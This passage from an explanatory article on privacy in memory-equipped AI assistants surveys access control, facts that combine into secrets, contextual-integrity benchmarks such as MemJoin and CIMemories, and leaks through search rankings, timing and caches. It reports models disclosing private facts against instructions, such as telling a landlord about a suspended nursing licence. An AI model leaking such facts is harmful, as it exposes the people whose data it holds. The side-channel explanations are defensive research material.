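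*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that dividing the weights is impractical, because secret knowledge and general ability are too entangled to separate without damaging the model. Its method instead adjusts the model's internal activity during each answer according to the user's permissions. This needs no retraining, but the secret knowledge stays in the weights, so the protection depends on the adjustment working every time. Keeping forbidden data out of training is cruder but much easier to trust.

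### Permitted facts that add up to a secret

Correct reader sets can still let a secret out. Suppose Chloe may read three harmless memories:

- The team's pay came to £52,000 in March.
- It came to £52,500 in April.
- Nobody joined or left, and only one colleague's pay changed in April.

She can work out that this colleague got a raise of £500 a month, which is the information in the pay review, m1, that she was not meant to see. If the assistant did the subtraction and saved the answer, the combination rule would label it as readable by Chloe, because she may read all three sources. The rule bases the label only on those sources, regardless of what the answer reveals.

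*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark of 288 such cases. In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another, and later encounters a directory showing that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a named clinic. No single session reveals where the user is going. An agent then does an ordinary task that doesn't require this fact, such as making a packing list.

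The researchers tested six memory systems with Qwen3.5-9B and instructed the model not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. They counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of three answers stated the whole secret. This happened in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when the model had the full history. The model completed only about a fifth of the tasks at best, so a more capable one might behave quite differently.

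LangMem had the lowest disclosure rate, but much of that appears to be due to lost information. It delivered all the parts of the secret in only 60.2% of trials. When all the parts arrived, the model stated the whole secret 13.8% of the time, almost the same as the 14.4% for A-Mem, which had the highest disclosure rate. In a separate test, removing the clues that connected the parts could change whether the model stated the secret, even though every sensitive value was still visible. A filter that looks for sensitive values one at a time would miss the effect of these clues.

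One defence is to forbid certain memories from appearing together. Lin and colleagues describe MemGov, which checks candidate memories against rules about which pairs are compatible. A rule that kept the March and April totals apart would block the subtraction within one context. Chloe could still ask for one total today and the other tomorrow, so the company would also need a record of what she has already seen, as in the Chinese Wall model. Someone also has to notice a dangerous combination before a rule can forbid it, which is hard because twenty memories have more than a million combinations of two or more, and the fact that completes a secret may arrive months after the others. The surest remedy is to give Chloe quarterly totals instead, but they are less useful to her.

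### The right reader but the wrong purpose

Ana and Ben are both allowed to read the pay review. If Ben asks the assistant to invite Ana to lunch and the invitation mentions their colleague's raise, every reader check passes, but the disclosure is still inappropriate. The reason, according to Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004), is that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that fit the norms of its setting. For example, a patient expects a doctor, but not a landlord, to know about a heart condition.

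In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow such norms. They invented ten people with an average of 147 personal facts each and put all of a person's facts in the model's context. The model then wrote messages for about 46 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. A fact might be necessary for one task and inappropriate to share in another.

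GPT-5 labeled which facts belonged in which message, answering as three personas with different attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed, which left an average of about 7 facts to share and 84 to withhold per task. They did not score the rest.

They then measured completeness, which is the share of necessary facts that the model included, and the violation rate. The violation rate is the share of facts that the model revealed at least once in a task where it should have withheld them, over five attempts at every task. This rate is deliberately harsh, since a fact with a 5% chance of leaking each time has about a 23% chance of leaking at least once in five attempts.

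| Model | Violations (%) | Completeness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 | 44 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 57 |
| o3 | 39 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46 | 53 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 69 | 58 |

These models are now old, but the way their leaks accumulated matters for any assistant with a long memory. With one attempt per task, GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% after one task, so a test of single messages would have found almost no leaks. The rate rose to 9.6% after 40 tasks. With five attempts per task, it reached 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts each time.

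The models often chose roughly the right subject but made mistakes about which details to share. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed and 14.3% of those it shouldn't have had. In other examples, a model told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence and gave a personnel office the case number of a divorce. Stronger privacy instructions reduced such leaks but also led the model to leave out more of the necessary facts.

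Training may help more. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a training method that kept the violation rate of a small Qwen model below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before training. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that harmless-looking fine-tuning, such as training a model to be more helpful, can make it worse at judging what to withhold. A company would therefore have to test its assistant for this again each time it fine-tunes it. Users could also write disclosure rules that stay with each memory, as in EP-Mem, a system that Lin and colleagues describe. This gives software definite rules to enforce, but users have to write a lot of them.

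*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that many of the benchmark's memories make sense only alongside others, and that a large part of the published data has no labels. Some labels are presumably missing on purpose, since the researchers left disputed facts unscored. The benchmark also tests single messages without tools, but agents doing office work seem to have similar trouble. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues report violation rates of 15.8% to 50.9% in simulated company workflows.

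### Signs that a hidden memory exists

Sometimes the existence of a memory is itself a secret. If Chloe learns that personnel has written many notes about redundancies, then even without reading the notes she can guess that job cuts are being considered.

Search rankings can reveal information about memories a user may not read. Text ranking commonly gives rare words more weight, for example ln(N/n) for a word that appears in *n* of N memories. Suppose the store holds 1,000 memories and Chloe searches for "redundancy backup". One memory she may read contains "redundancy", and another contains "backup", which appears in 20 memories altogether. If no other memory mentions redundancy, that word has a weight of 6.9, compared with 3.9 for "backup", so the redundancy memory comes first. If 49 hidden memories also mention redundancy, its weight falls to 3.0 and the order reverses. The order therefore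 gives Chloe evidence about the hidden memories, even though she has read none of them.

Liu's software stops hidden memories from taking up places in the results, but its guarantee doesn't cover these shared statistics. Calculating them separately for each group of readers would fix this, but a company with many overlapping groups would then have to store and update many sets of statistics.

Response times can also hint that a forbidden memory exists. Even if missing and forbidden memories get the same "not found" reply, the reply for a forbidden one takes slightly longer if the software has to load the memory before rejecting the request. Checking permissions before loading anything removes this particular difference. Holding every reply until a fixed time hides other timing differences too, but makes every search as slow as the slowest one allowed.

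A shared cache can leak in the same way. If Ben's question about the outage is already in the cache, Chloe may get an unusually fast reply when she asks the same question, or she may get Ben's answer. The usual defence is to keep a separate cache for each reader set and clear it whenever permissions change, which makes the system repeat more work. Deleting the visible text is not enough, because some caches hold a model's internal numerical state. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model made different decisions when it used cached state than when it processed the same text afresh, because the cached state still held information from the context in which the system had built it.
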